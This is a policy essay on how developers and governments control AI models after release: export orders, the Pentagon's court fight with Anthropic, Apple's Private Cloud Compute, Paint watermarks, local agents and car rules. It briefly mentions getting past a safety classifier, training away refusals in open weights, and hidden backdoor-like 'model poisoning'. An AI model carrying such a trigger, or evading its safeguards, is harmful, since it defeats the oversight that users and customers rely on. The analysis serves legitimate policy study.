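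Commerce could reply that a model's answers reveal more than the output of most cloud services, because a rival can use them for distillation, as Anthropic accuses Alibaba of doing. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code. A skilled programmer can do this approximately, with much effort, but the deemed-export rule still excludes object code. The essay argues that access to a model likewise should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

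The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Officials could reasonably worry more about a company that sends a model millions of automated questions than about a programmer who reverse-engineers one product. But that worry would justify limits on bulk collection, not on a foreign student who asks for help with an essay, because the student is not distilling the model. The object-code exclusion also covers only foreigners inside the United States, so the comparison is weaker for users abroad.

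It is unclear whether other laws would have helped. US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, under a statute that lets the president restrict many dealings with foreigners in an emergency. But that statute protects "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. Legion Legaltech, a company that sued over the order on 23 June, has made this argument.

Reddie takes a broader view, in which a foreigner's use of a hosted model carries an ability across the border even though the technology stays behind, and a government may have good reason to care about the ability. That is a strong argument for Congress to write a new rule, but the word "release" makes it harder to read the present rule that way. The Harvard essay calls the order's legal basis "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein is somewhat more sympathetic to the government and finds the general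 framework plausible on its face, but also thinks it far from clear that remote use is an export. For ordinary customers, the case against Commerce looks stronger. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, which made a ruling much less urgent.

### Controls that still work after publication

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot stop people from using them by suspending their accounts. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026), a former State Department lawyer now at the Law Reform Institute, accepts that developers lose control at that point but argues that export controls can still work if governments apply them "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that many people's activity has to pass through and that only a few companies control. Downloads are a poor chokepoint because anyone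 with a copy of the weights can make another.

The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips. Those chips matter for open models too, because the largest need several servers to run at full quality. A foreign company can avoid the restriction by renting chips in someone else's data centre, perhaps in a third country, and using them over the internet. Sen. McCormick's office (2025), speaking for the Senate sponsors of a bill on the subject, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreign customers train AI models this way.

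The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, according to a Congressional Research Service summary on Congress Docket. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains that officials would first have to find that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still with the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*.

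Supporters of the bill, such as the advocacy group FDD Action in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), see it as closing a loophole, because companies barred from buying a chip can currently use it through the cloud. Crowell & Moring expects significant disruption for cloud companies, which would have to apply export rules to services they have long treated as exempt.

The bill would require a licence to connect to a controlled item over a network. Its supporters talk mostly about chips, but the definition in the summary covers any "item subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". If a model's weights are such an item, the bill could give Commerce a much firmer basis for an order like the one in June. It might even cover a foreign student in Boston who uses a server in Virginia, since the definition depends on whether the user is away from the item, not on whether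 the user is abroad.

The bill also weakens the argument that Commerce already has this power. Rozenshtein takes the House's vote as a sign that existing law does not normally reach foreign use of hosted software. This is only modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing power. But the sponsors said that BIS had no such authority over rented chips, rather than that the law was unclear.

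The bill could affect a foreign company that runs a downloaded open model on rented American chips. The cloud provider would need to know who the customer is and whether it needs a licence, which is close to the role Heim and colleagues proposed for cloud companies. The bill would not affect someone who runs a compressed version of the model on a home computer. Controls on chips therefore work better against training and large-scale services than against a single user with a modest machine.

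Some US officials have considered a more direct approach. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes suggestions that the administration would soon impose export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. The article opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duties to reduce risk as developers of closed ones. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) proposes abandoning export controls that miss their aims and focusing instead on the companies that provide access to models. Those companies include hosts of open models, so this approach has some use after a model's weights are published, but only when users access the model through a host.

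### The same order with public weights

If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5 on 9 June and Lutnick had sent the same letter three days later, the letter would probably have had no legal force, because the regulations do not cover published technology. It would also have come too late, since at the download rate of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, people would already have downloaded Fable 5 about 300,000 times. A model of its size might attract fewer downloads because few people have the hardware to run it, but one copy on a foreign server would be enough to supply everyone else.

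Anthropic could still have stopped offering the model on its own service, and American hosts might have followed if the government had found a way to compel them. This would have inconvenienced people who rely on a hosted version. Foreign hosts could have kept offering the model, and anyone with a copy and suitable machines could have kept running it. The foreigners most able to ignore the order would have been well-equipped organisations, including the military intelligence agencies named in the regulation that Lutnick cited.

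If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights, it could not have repaired the model for everyone. The new classifier works because every request to Fable 5 passes through Anthropic's systems or those of its cloud partners. People who run the weights themselves can leave out the classifier, so they would not need Amazon's technique to get past it. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, publishing the weights would also have given something close to Mythos 5 to anyone able to run it and train away its remaining refusals.

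The June agreement would also have been less useful if people had their own copies of the model, because Anthropic could not have reported what they did with them. Anthropic can report malicious activity to the government because it can see activity on its own service, and it was then keeping Fable 5 logs for 30 days.

Public weights for Fable 5 would have had some advantages in June. American customers would not have lost a tool overnight because of a dispute about foreigners, and foreign customers would have had a model that the US government could not switch off. Independent researchers could also have tried Amazon's technique on the model itself, which most of them could not use while the two sides argued about how dangerous it was.

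The government would have had the same leverage over Anthropic only before publication, while Anthropic still controlled every copy. An order at that stage would have barred publication, which raises a constitutional problem. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

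An American licensing system would still not cover developers in other countries. Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July, less than four weeks after Fable 5 came back. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) places Kimi K3 within one generation of the best American models. Even if Commerce found the authority to stop American companies from hosting it, people who already had the weights could keep running it.

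## The Pentagon dispute over a supplier's control of its model

A developer can also give a customer a working copy of a closed model, which leaves the developer with no account to suspend. The US military runs Claude this way. In March 2026 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. A senior official had warned that the company might disable Claude during a military operation, though Anthropic had no technical means of doing so. The department still won one of the two lawsuits that followed, partly because the judges considered the newer versions the military would need as well as the copy it already had.

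### Two limits in a contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), their relations with Anthropic were good until 2026. Anthropic obtained clearance for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon received special versions of Claude, called Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partner companies. The terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could identify a target, decide that it met the criteria for an attack, and launch the weapon by itself.

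In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control lethal weapons on its own, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law. Officials did not want a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told Anthropic that his other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

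Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, later pointed out that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threatened label treated it as a danger.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The government later conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. In early March the department issued formal designations under two procurement laws and gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude.

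The two sides fought over contract wording because Anthropic had few other ways to enforce its limits. On its own service, Anthropic can look for misuse and ban accounts, but it cannot see how the military uses Claude Gov. Lin described the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic would have learned of a breach by the Pentagon only if somebody told the company.

### How a closed model reaches a network its developer cannot enter

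Anthropic hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Before anyone relies on it, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

The model does not change after approval. Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down the model, or read the prompts. A monitoring program in Claude Gov gives prompts risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which goes through the same tests before the Pentagon decides whether to install it.

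Two Anthropic executives gave this account, and they had good reason to play down the company's power. But the government produced no evidence against it and narrowed its own claims as the case went on. On 17 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, declared it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

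Google has similarly little access to the disconnected version of Gemini once a customer has installed it.

Only the customer can therefore see how Claude is used, so nobody at Anthropic would know if an officer had it compile files on protesters.

Most of the power to revoke the model also passes to the customer. The Pentagon can switch Claude off at any time and Anthropic cannot, but Anthropic still decides whether to offer another version and how to train it. A supplier in this position can only withhold new versions and let the customer's model go out of date, which takes months.

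The customer and the supplier each hold part of what an auditor needs. The customer has a fixed model and can keep complete logs, but only the supplier knows how it trained the model. Testers can try only a small share of the prompts the model will receive in use, so a supplier might succeed in hiding a harmful response to a rare phrase.

The Pentagon's lawyers called this danger "model poisoning". They offered no evidence that the existing tests would miss it, and they did not claim that the department's audit of Anthropic's software had found any.

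### The ruling against one designation

The designation before Lin rested on section 3252, a 2011 law on sensitive military computer systems. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier because of the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Congress worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code. On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled that the law applies to covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

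Lin observed that many of the Pentagon's software suppliers could try to hide something in an update, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because it had questioned the Pentagon and argued with it in public. She concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand.

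The timing supports her. In the memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. He would hardly have been finishing a new contract with Anthropic if he had seriously expected the company to commit sabotage.

The government's account of the designation's scope is also hard to reconcile with a fear of poisoned models. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government's lawyers said contractors could still use Claude to write software for a national security system. A poisoned model could write compromised software, which would then run inside the systems the designation was meant to protect.

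Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

### The ruling for the other designation

The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. This law defines supply chain risk more widely, to include the risk that "any person", adversary or not, may "manipulate" a product to "deny" or "disrupt" its function. On 25 September 2026 Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the designation, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

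Writing for the D.C. Circuit majority in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Katsas began with Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude that stop the model from performing some tasks. Unlike an account ban, these restrictions still work inside a network that Anthropic cannot reach. Katsas wrote that they had blocked government users' requests more than once. He added that a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would perform as needed.

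Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority answered that Anthropic reshapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a criticism of the ruling by the technology trade association CCIA, explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it, neither of which requires a bad motive.

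A customer can depend heavily on a supplier that has no access to its machines. Katsas pressed this point at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that he said everyone knew the Pentagon would need a different model three months later. The military can reject an update it distrusts, but then it has to keep using an ageing model or replace the supplier.

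The majority's examples are less persuasive. The refusals the government cited repeatedly in California happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The overseas operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and the media reported that Anthropic had raised concerns about it with Palantir, a military contractor. But Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to how the military had used Claude.

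The majority's reasoning is also hard to limit to Anthropic, because every developer trains its models to do some things and avoid others. Even open-weight models come with restrictions their developer chose, although the customer can remove many of them with further training.

Henderson read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that it refers to deliberate subversion by deceptive means and does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Her reading seems the more natural one, because a supplier that announces in advance what its product will not do gives the customer a reason to shop elsewhere, which people would not usually call tampering. Henderson also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

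The majority answered that the Pentagon also receives Claude inside other contractors' products, and that a single exclusion spared it from examining every such use. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably deal with subcontractors, and noted that Michael had not mentioned the problem in his memo.

Both rulings stand for now because the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases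 since 2018. *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026) listed the case as ongoing in November.

### Customers outside the United States

The Pentagon had feared that somebody else could switch off a model it relied on. In June this happened to foreign customers, when the export order cut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The damage was probably modest, because the models were three days old and Anthropic's earlier ones kept working. But a finance ministry planning to run its tax service on an American model now had to consider what a similar order would do after three years of use. Unlike the Pentagon, it would not have 180 days to find a replacement.

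The obvious protection is to hold the weights, because an order to the developer cannot stop a model that runs on the ministry's own machines. The ministry could buy a closed model for an isolated data centre, as the Pentagon did, or download open weights.

A closed model in the ministry's own building would survive a sudden shutdown, but the ministry would still rely on the supplier for new versions and on the supplier's government for permission to receive them. The AI Diffusion Rule would have barred most foreign organisations from storing the most powerful closed weights. The ministry would also need a continuing legal right to use its copy, because a public body can hardly collect taxes with software it has no right to run, even if the file may still work after the licence ends.

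Open weights remove most of these difficulties, and the ministry can adapt them to its own language and laws. If it chose Kimi K3, for example, it could keep running the model without Moonshot's cooperation, but it would still need Moonshot or another developer to keep publishing better ones. If no one did, the ministry would have the Pentagon's problem of being stuck with a model that no longer improves, and it would have no supplier to negotiate with.

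The ministry would also have to pay for servers, even when they sat idle, and for staff to run and protect them. If it wanted to escape Washington's influence over its software, it might still face that influence when buying hardware, because of US controls on chips. It would have to do its own monitoring, and find or build a filter whenever someone discovered a new way around the model's safeguards.

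For many organisations, a reserve model makes more sense than complete independence. They could use a hosted model for most work and keep a smaller open one, already tested, for services that cannot stop. The reserve would not have to match the best American model. If a tax office lost its main system, for example, a somewhat weaker model might process returns well enough.

### Who gets hurt by a shutdown

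Revoking access protects people who are in danger but have no part in the contract. The users of the chikungunya platform and the company that sold it to them wanted access to continue, but people who might catch an altered virus had no say. Anthropic could act for them because it could see the misuse and ban the accounts. If the Pentagon used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic could neither see the misuse nor ban the accounts. Americans would then depend on courts, Congress and the Pentagon's own inspectors, and Amodei complained that the law those institutions apply has not caught up with AI.

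Revocation is a risk to the customer when the shutdown could hurt people, or when the reason for it has nothing to do with what the customer did. Soldiers who rely on a model to sort incoming intelligence could die if it stopped during a battle, whether or not the supplier's objection is justified. A foreign hospital could lose its model through no fault of its own, because researchers elsewhere found a way around the safeguards, and its patients may be worse off. Carmakers' power to change vehicles remotely raises a similar worry about foreign control.

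The Pentagon's arrangement deals with this risk fairly well. A supplier that objects to a customer's conduct can decline to provide the next version, and the customer has months to find another supplier. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. But a customer that is abusing the model also gets those months, which matters much more with an army or an intelligence service than with a hospital. For hosted models, a contract or a law could require suppliers to give notice before withdrawing a model from essential services, but let them cut off a customer immediately if there is evidence that this customer has misused it. That exception would have covered very few of the customers affected by the June order, which stopped everyone at once because of a weakness in the model.

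## Hybrid systems that split work between device and cloud

Most AI on phones and laptops keeps a working connection to its supplier, unlike the Pentagon's copy of Claude. If an iPhone user asks for a picture of a lighthouse in Apple's Image Playground app, the phone sends the description to a server that Apple designed so that its own staff cannot read users' requests. Microsoft Paint can draw the same picture on the chip of a suitably equipped Windows computer, but it first sends the description to Microsoft for checking. Apple therefore learns less about a picture made in its cloud than Microsoft learns about one made on the user's own computer.

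### What an Apple device sends out

Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features in Apple's phones, tablets and computers, uses five models, two on the device and three on servers. Apple runs two of the server models, one for general use and one for images, on its own chips. The third and most capable handles complex reasoning and tasks that involve other software, and runs on NVIDIA chips in Google's data centres.

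An on-device program called the orchestrator coordinates each request. Infinity Compliance's *Inside Apple's AI architecture* quotes Apple's Craig Federighi as saying the orchestrator draws on actions inside apps, an index of the user's personal content, and what is on the screen.

Apple's privacy page explains only in general terms that the device may use a server when a task needs more computing power than it has. Ranking notifications by importance, for example, happens on the phone. Thoughtworks, a consultancy, describes a small local model that first checks whether it can handle the task. Long inputs, multi-step reasoning and material from several sources make the device more likely to call a server. According to 9to5Mac (2026), new Siri requests can go to the device, Apple's servers or Google's, and move outward only when necessary.

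### How a phone checks a server

The server has to decrypt a phone's request before a large model can process it. Users of an ordinary cloud service have to trust the company's promise about what happens to their data next. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service of the same name that lets the phone check much of that promise before it sends any data.

The check relies on a fingerprint, a short string calculated from an entire piece of software. Even a slight change to the software changes the fingerprint. Apple lists the fingerprint of every version of its server software in a public log, and it cannot remove an entry without detection. It also publishes the software, so researchers can look for code that stores or leaks requests and confirm that the version they studied matches the log.

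Each server has a secure chip that protects its keys from copying. Before putting a server into use, Apple inspects its components and issues a certificate for its keys, while an outside observer monitors the process. When the server starts, its hardware allows only software Apple has signed to run, and measures that software to produce the fingerprint.

When the phone needs to send a request to the cloud, it gets a list of available servers. Each server provides a signed attestation of its software's fingerprint, along with a public key for encrypting messages to it. The phone checks that the server has a valid certificate and that the fingerprint appears in the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only the servers it has checked can open it. According to Apple's support page, if the fingerprint doesn't match the log, the phone doesn't send the request and shows the user an alert.

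Suppose an Apple engineer wants to read people's requests. The engineer can't read them on the equipment that directs traffic to the servers, because they are still encrypted there. The server software also has no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose log that the engineer could use. Adding one of these would change the software's fingerprint, and phones would reject the altered server unless Apple put the new version in the public log. Taking the server's storage afterwards would also fail, because the server deletes each request after answering it and changes its storage keys at every restart.

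Apple also makes it hard to single out one person. An outside company relays each request and hides the phone's network address. The phone presents a single-use credential to show that it is allowed to use the service, and this credential does not identify the phone's owner. Someone who broke into one server would therefore struggle to steer a particular politician's requests to it.

Apple may still record the approximate size of a request, the feature that produced it and how long it took. It says it does not link this information to the user's account.

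### Where the check falls short

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's review of the design, points out that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple also signs the server software and writes the phone software that does the checking. If Apple were dishonest, it could certify a machine that misreported what software it was running. Apple would have to get past several of its own teams and the outside observer to do this, but users cannot rule it out.

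Another gap is that phones may trust a version of the server software for weeks before researchers can examine it, because Apple promises to release each version within 90 days of logging it. The log would still show afterwards that Apple had approved that version, so secretly recording user data would be risky for the company.

Attestation shows which software a server is running, but a server can pass this check even if its approved software contains mistakes. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a path traversal flaw in Private Cloud Compute. This type of bug can give an attacker access to files outside the folder a program is supposed to use. The researcher who found the flaw received $150,000, which is some evidence that opening the system to inspection attracts useful scrutiny.

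Ernst & Young also audited Apple's controls over preparing and certifying servers, and its *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026) concluded that they were effective in the year to April 2026. The audit did not cover the performance or integrity of the AI, or requests that the device or ChatGPT handles.

Apple announced in June, after that year had ended, that its largest model would run in Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software there and records all the Google hardware in a ledger that nobody can secretly alter. For components that an attacker could use to extract user data, the attestation relies on hardware from at least two independent vendors. This partly answers Trail of Bits, since no single manufacturer can vouch for those components alone. But Apple still decides which software its devices trust. It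 also said in June that it would phase in the full set of protections for the Google version over the summer.

### Google's service, and what these services cannot do

Google launched a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Pixel phones connect to it through servers whose processors encrypt their memory, so even Google cannot view the data, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Google's technical brief adds that these servers run only attested software and that administrators cannot access them. Google also offers the method to other companies. Sambi describes tools that let an app check a server before sending it encrypted prompts.

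Google and Apple are both moving away from servers that retain nothing between requests. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduces persistent memory that works across a user's devices, though Pogorelec (2026), in *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users*, describes it as still planned. According to a comparison by ConductAtlas, Apple's revised security guide now includes an agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests while the connection lasts.

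Deleting data protects people from subpoenas as well as theft. According to the Cloud Security Alliance post introducing OpenPCC, a proposed open standard for such services, the only way to guarantee that nobody can subpoena a prompt is not to store it. If a service keeps a lasting memory, that memory can be subpoenaed, and the user's protection depends on who can decrypt it.

The same design prevents most of the monitoring that Anthropic does. Apple could put a filter on the phone or inside the server, but its staff could not read a suspicious conversation or compare it with one from the previous week. They also could not ban the person responsible, because the credential does not reveal who sent the request. The gain in privacy seems worth the loss of monitoring for an assistant that summarises email, but that loss would be much harder to justify for a model that can help someone alter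 a virus.

### Local models with remote control

Microsoft Paint reverses Apple's arrangement. CyberInsider reports an analysis by Xusheng Li, a software engineer who reverse-engineered recent versions of Paint and Microsoft Photos. Before Paint draws anything, it sends the user's prompt and chosen style to a Microsoft server. The server returns a revised prompt and a 16-byte number unique to the request. A model on the user's computer then draws the picture, and Paint hides the number in the pixels through changes too small to notice. Paint also writes the number into the file's Content Credentials, a record of how the image was made. Users can turn off the visible Copilot logo, but this doesn't remove the hidden number.

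Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* reports that Paint returns an error instead of a picture if it cannot embed the number, while Photos delivers the picture anyway. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* reports that Paint's local feature requires a Microsoft account and an internet connection.

The credentials name a method called "invismark", which is also the name of a watermark that Microsoft researchers had published two years earlier. *InvisMark* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports recovering more than 97% of the hidden bits after various alterations to an image. If Paint uses the same method, the number could survive edits that strip out the credentials.

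Li found a new number for each picture. The number leads to a person only if Microsoft keeps a record of who made the request, and Li could not check this without access to Microsoft's servers. Office Watch therefore goes further than the evidence when it calls the number a tag for each user. Nobody outside Microsoft could use the number to trace a picture without the company's records.

It makes sense for Microsoft to check prompts online, because it can update a filter on a server as soon as people find a way around it, whereas a filter inside Paint could change only with the next software update. The drawbacks are that Microsoft sees what people ask for, and that people can't generate images offline even though the model is already on their computer.

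*Models on Device, Governance in the Cloud*, a blog post, claims that all the large vendors do something similar with on-device AI, but its comparison of six vendors doesn't support this. The OpenAI, Google and Adobe tools it lists run in the cloud, so their controls would be expected to be there too. Meta's entry depends on the product. Apple's photo editing runs on the device and adds an invisible watermark that users cannot disable, but the post found no sign that a server issues a number for each picture. Microsoft is therefore the post's only clear example of local generation under online control. Google's Gemini Nano, which is not in the comparison, also counts against the claim, because both the model and its safety features run on the phone.

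Suppliers more often keep looser control through updates, as Google does with Gemini Nano. GZERO Media's *The geopolitics of on-device AI* describes a scenario in which governments use updates too. They would write short instructions about national norms and values, which device makers would load into the local model according to the user's location. Users could override these instructions in the article's scenario, but a less liberal government might not allow that. Such a system could change the answers of millions of local models without anyone reading users' questions.

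### Agents that act on the user's machine

A local agent program that calls a cloud model divides the work differently. According to its documentation, Coder, a product that runs agents for programmers, uses a controlling program to send prompts to the model's host and interpret the replies. This program passes any instructions to a workspace, the computer that runs the commands and changes the files. The host never communicates with the workspace directly.

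Suppose an accountant tells an agent to delete duplicate invoices from a folder. The program sends the request and a list of file names to the host, and the model replies with a short script, which the accountant's computer runs. The host doesn't see the contents of the invoices unless the program sends them. If the script deletes 400 files and returns only "done", the host can't tell what the script did. Only the accountant's computer can hold a record of which files were deleted and whether the accountant approved the step, and only if a program was keeping one.

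Somebody usually has to install a monitoring program. Wazuh's *Endpoint agent* describes a collector that runs on the user's machine and records the machine's traffic with model hosts and the agent's use of tools. It stores the records while the machine is offline and later sends them to a cloud service, so the company that runs the service may also see them. NVIDIA advises businesses to gather all workspace logs in one place, where security teams can look for suspicious behaviour, but few people at home will install a collector or gather their logs this way.

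The host cannot easily tell whether the accountant was allowed to delete the invoices. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns companies that a valid login does not establish which actions an agent may take, and tells their security teams to verify whom the agent is acting for. The host can suspend the account if it suspects misuse. This stops further instructions, but a script already running will continue, and the accountant can connect the program to another company's model.

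An investigator would therefore want both the host's logs, which contain the script, and the computer's logs, which record the deletions. If a law required only the host to keep logs, the investigator could see what the model proposed but might not find out what happened to the files.

### One request through a hybrid assistant

Suppose a tenant asks Siri to compare a new lease with the old one, both in the tenant's email, and to add the deadline for giving notice to the calendar. If the phone sends the comparison to Private Cloud Compute, the request passes through the first five steps in the table. The last row covers a tenant who uses ChatGPT for the comparison instead.

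| Step | Who can read the content | Who can stop or change the step | What an examiner could check later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phone finds the leases | The tenant (the email provider already has the messages) | The tenant; Apple, through software updates | The emails |
| A model on the phone judges that the task is too hard for it | The tenant | The tenant; Apple, through software updates | The phone's software, but probably no record of this decision |
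| The phone checks the servers and sends the leases | Nobody on the way; Apple may record the approximate size and the feature used | The phone, if a check fails; Apple, by closing the service | An entry in the tenant's report, if the tenant has turned it on |
| A server compares the leases | Nobody, if the server works as Apple describes | Apple; also Google, if the server is in its data centre | The published server software, but no stored copy of the leases or the answer |
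| The phone adds the deadline to the calendar | The tenant | The tenant | The calendar entry |
| Alternative: ChatGPT compares the leases | OpenAI | The tenant, Apple or OpenAI | The tenant's report, and OpenAI's logs for as long as it keeps them |

The report in the table is a file Apple users can export. It lists requests the device sent to Private Cloud Compute or to outside services such as ChatGPT. According to Apple's instructions for the Mac, it can cover the last 15 minutes or the last seven days.

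If the assistant got the deadline wrong, the tenant might not discover the mistake until months later. By then the report would be gone unless the tenant had exported it, and Apple would have no copy of the exchange. Researchers could establish which software Apple had approved for its servers that day, but not what answer the tenant received. If the tenant had used ChatGPT, there would be better evidence as long as OpenAI still had its logs, but OpenAI could also have read both leases.

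### Rules for a product that changes category

If the tenant had asked only when the next appointment was, the phone could probably have answered by itself. The same assistant can therefore be a local system for one question and a cloud-hosted one for the next, and the user may not notice. Apple can also move a feature from the server to the phone in an update. If a law applied only to cloud-hosted AI, the company's duties might change from minute to minute.

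A law based on where the model runs would also cover the wrong companies. If lawmakers exempted local models on the grounds that nobody can observe their use, Paint would be exempt even though Microsoft receives the prompts. If they required every host to look for misuse and keep logs, Apple would have to remove the protections that make its service private.

Lawmakers could instead base each duty on what a company can do. A company that receives readable prompts could have duties about confidentiality, retention and when to warn the police. These duties would apply to Microsoft for Paint but not to Apple for Private Cloud Compute. A company that can change or disable a model remotely, as both Microsoft and Apple can, could have duties to secure its updates and notify users. The European Union takes a related approach in its product-security law, which treats some remote data processing as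 part of the product that depends on it.

Companies might respond by adopting sealed servers to avoid the duties that come with readable prompts. Lawmakers could accept this for ordinary assistants and still require more of the most capable models, which would combine an architecture trigger with a capability trigger. They could, for example, require a filter for requests about dangerous viruses, which would not need human access to conversations. If the filter were part of the published server software, a regulator could inspect it and use attestation to confirm that the servers were running that version.

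Similar techniques could help with testing. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports a trial in which Google DeepMind tested a small Gemini model using cryptographic protections meant to keep both the test questions and the model's weights confidential. An outside examiner could use such a system to test a closed model without receiving its weights or giving the developer a chance to train the model on the questions in advance.

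## Connected-vehicle rules in the United States and China

A modern car is also a hybrid system. Its own computers run the brakes, the navigation screen and any self-driving software, while a radio link lets the manufacturer collect data and send updates. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department banned some Chinese and Russian technology from cars with such a link. In July 2026 China's industry ministry issued a safety standard that reportedly makes the link compulsory for new models with driver assistance. Both governments had to decide who may observe and control a machine after its sale.

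### Which cars and parts the US rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, also wrote the US connected-vehicle rule. It relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which also supports US sanctions on Russia. BIS's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025) explains that China and Russia can legally compel companies under their jurisdiction to cooperate with their intelligence services. A carmaker or supplier with access to a car's systems might therefore have to copy drivers' data for the state or let it interfere with cars remotely.

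BIS first considered six vehicle systems, including driver assistance and battery management. Most public comments asked for a narrower scope, and BIS kept only two, those that connect a car to the outside world and those that drive it without a human.

The rule's text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, defines a connected vehicle as a road vehicle of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) that communicates by radio "with any other network or device". Pairing with the driver's phone over Bluetooth is enough, so nearly every new car qualifies. A car with no radio link falls outside the rule, regardless of who made it or how well it drives itself. This rule would not stop the Chinese carmaker BYD, for example, from selling such a car in the United States.

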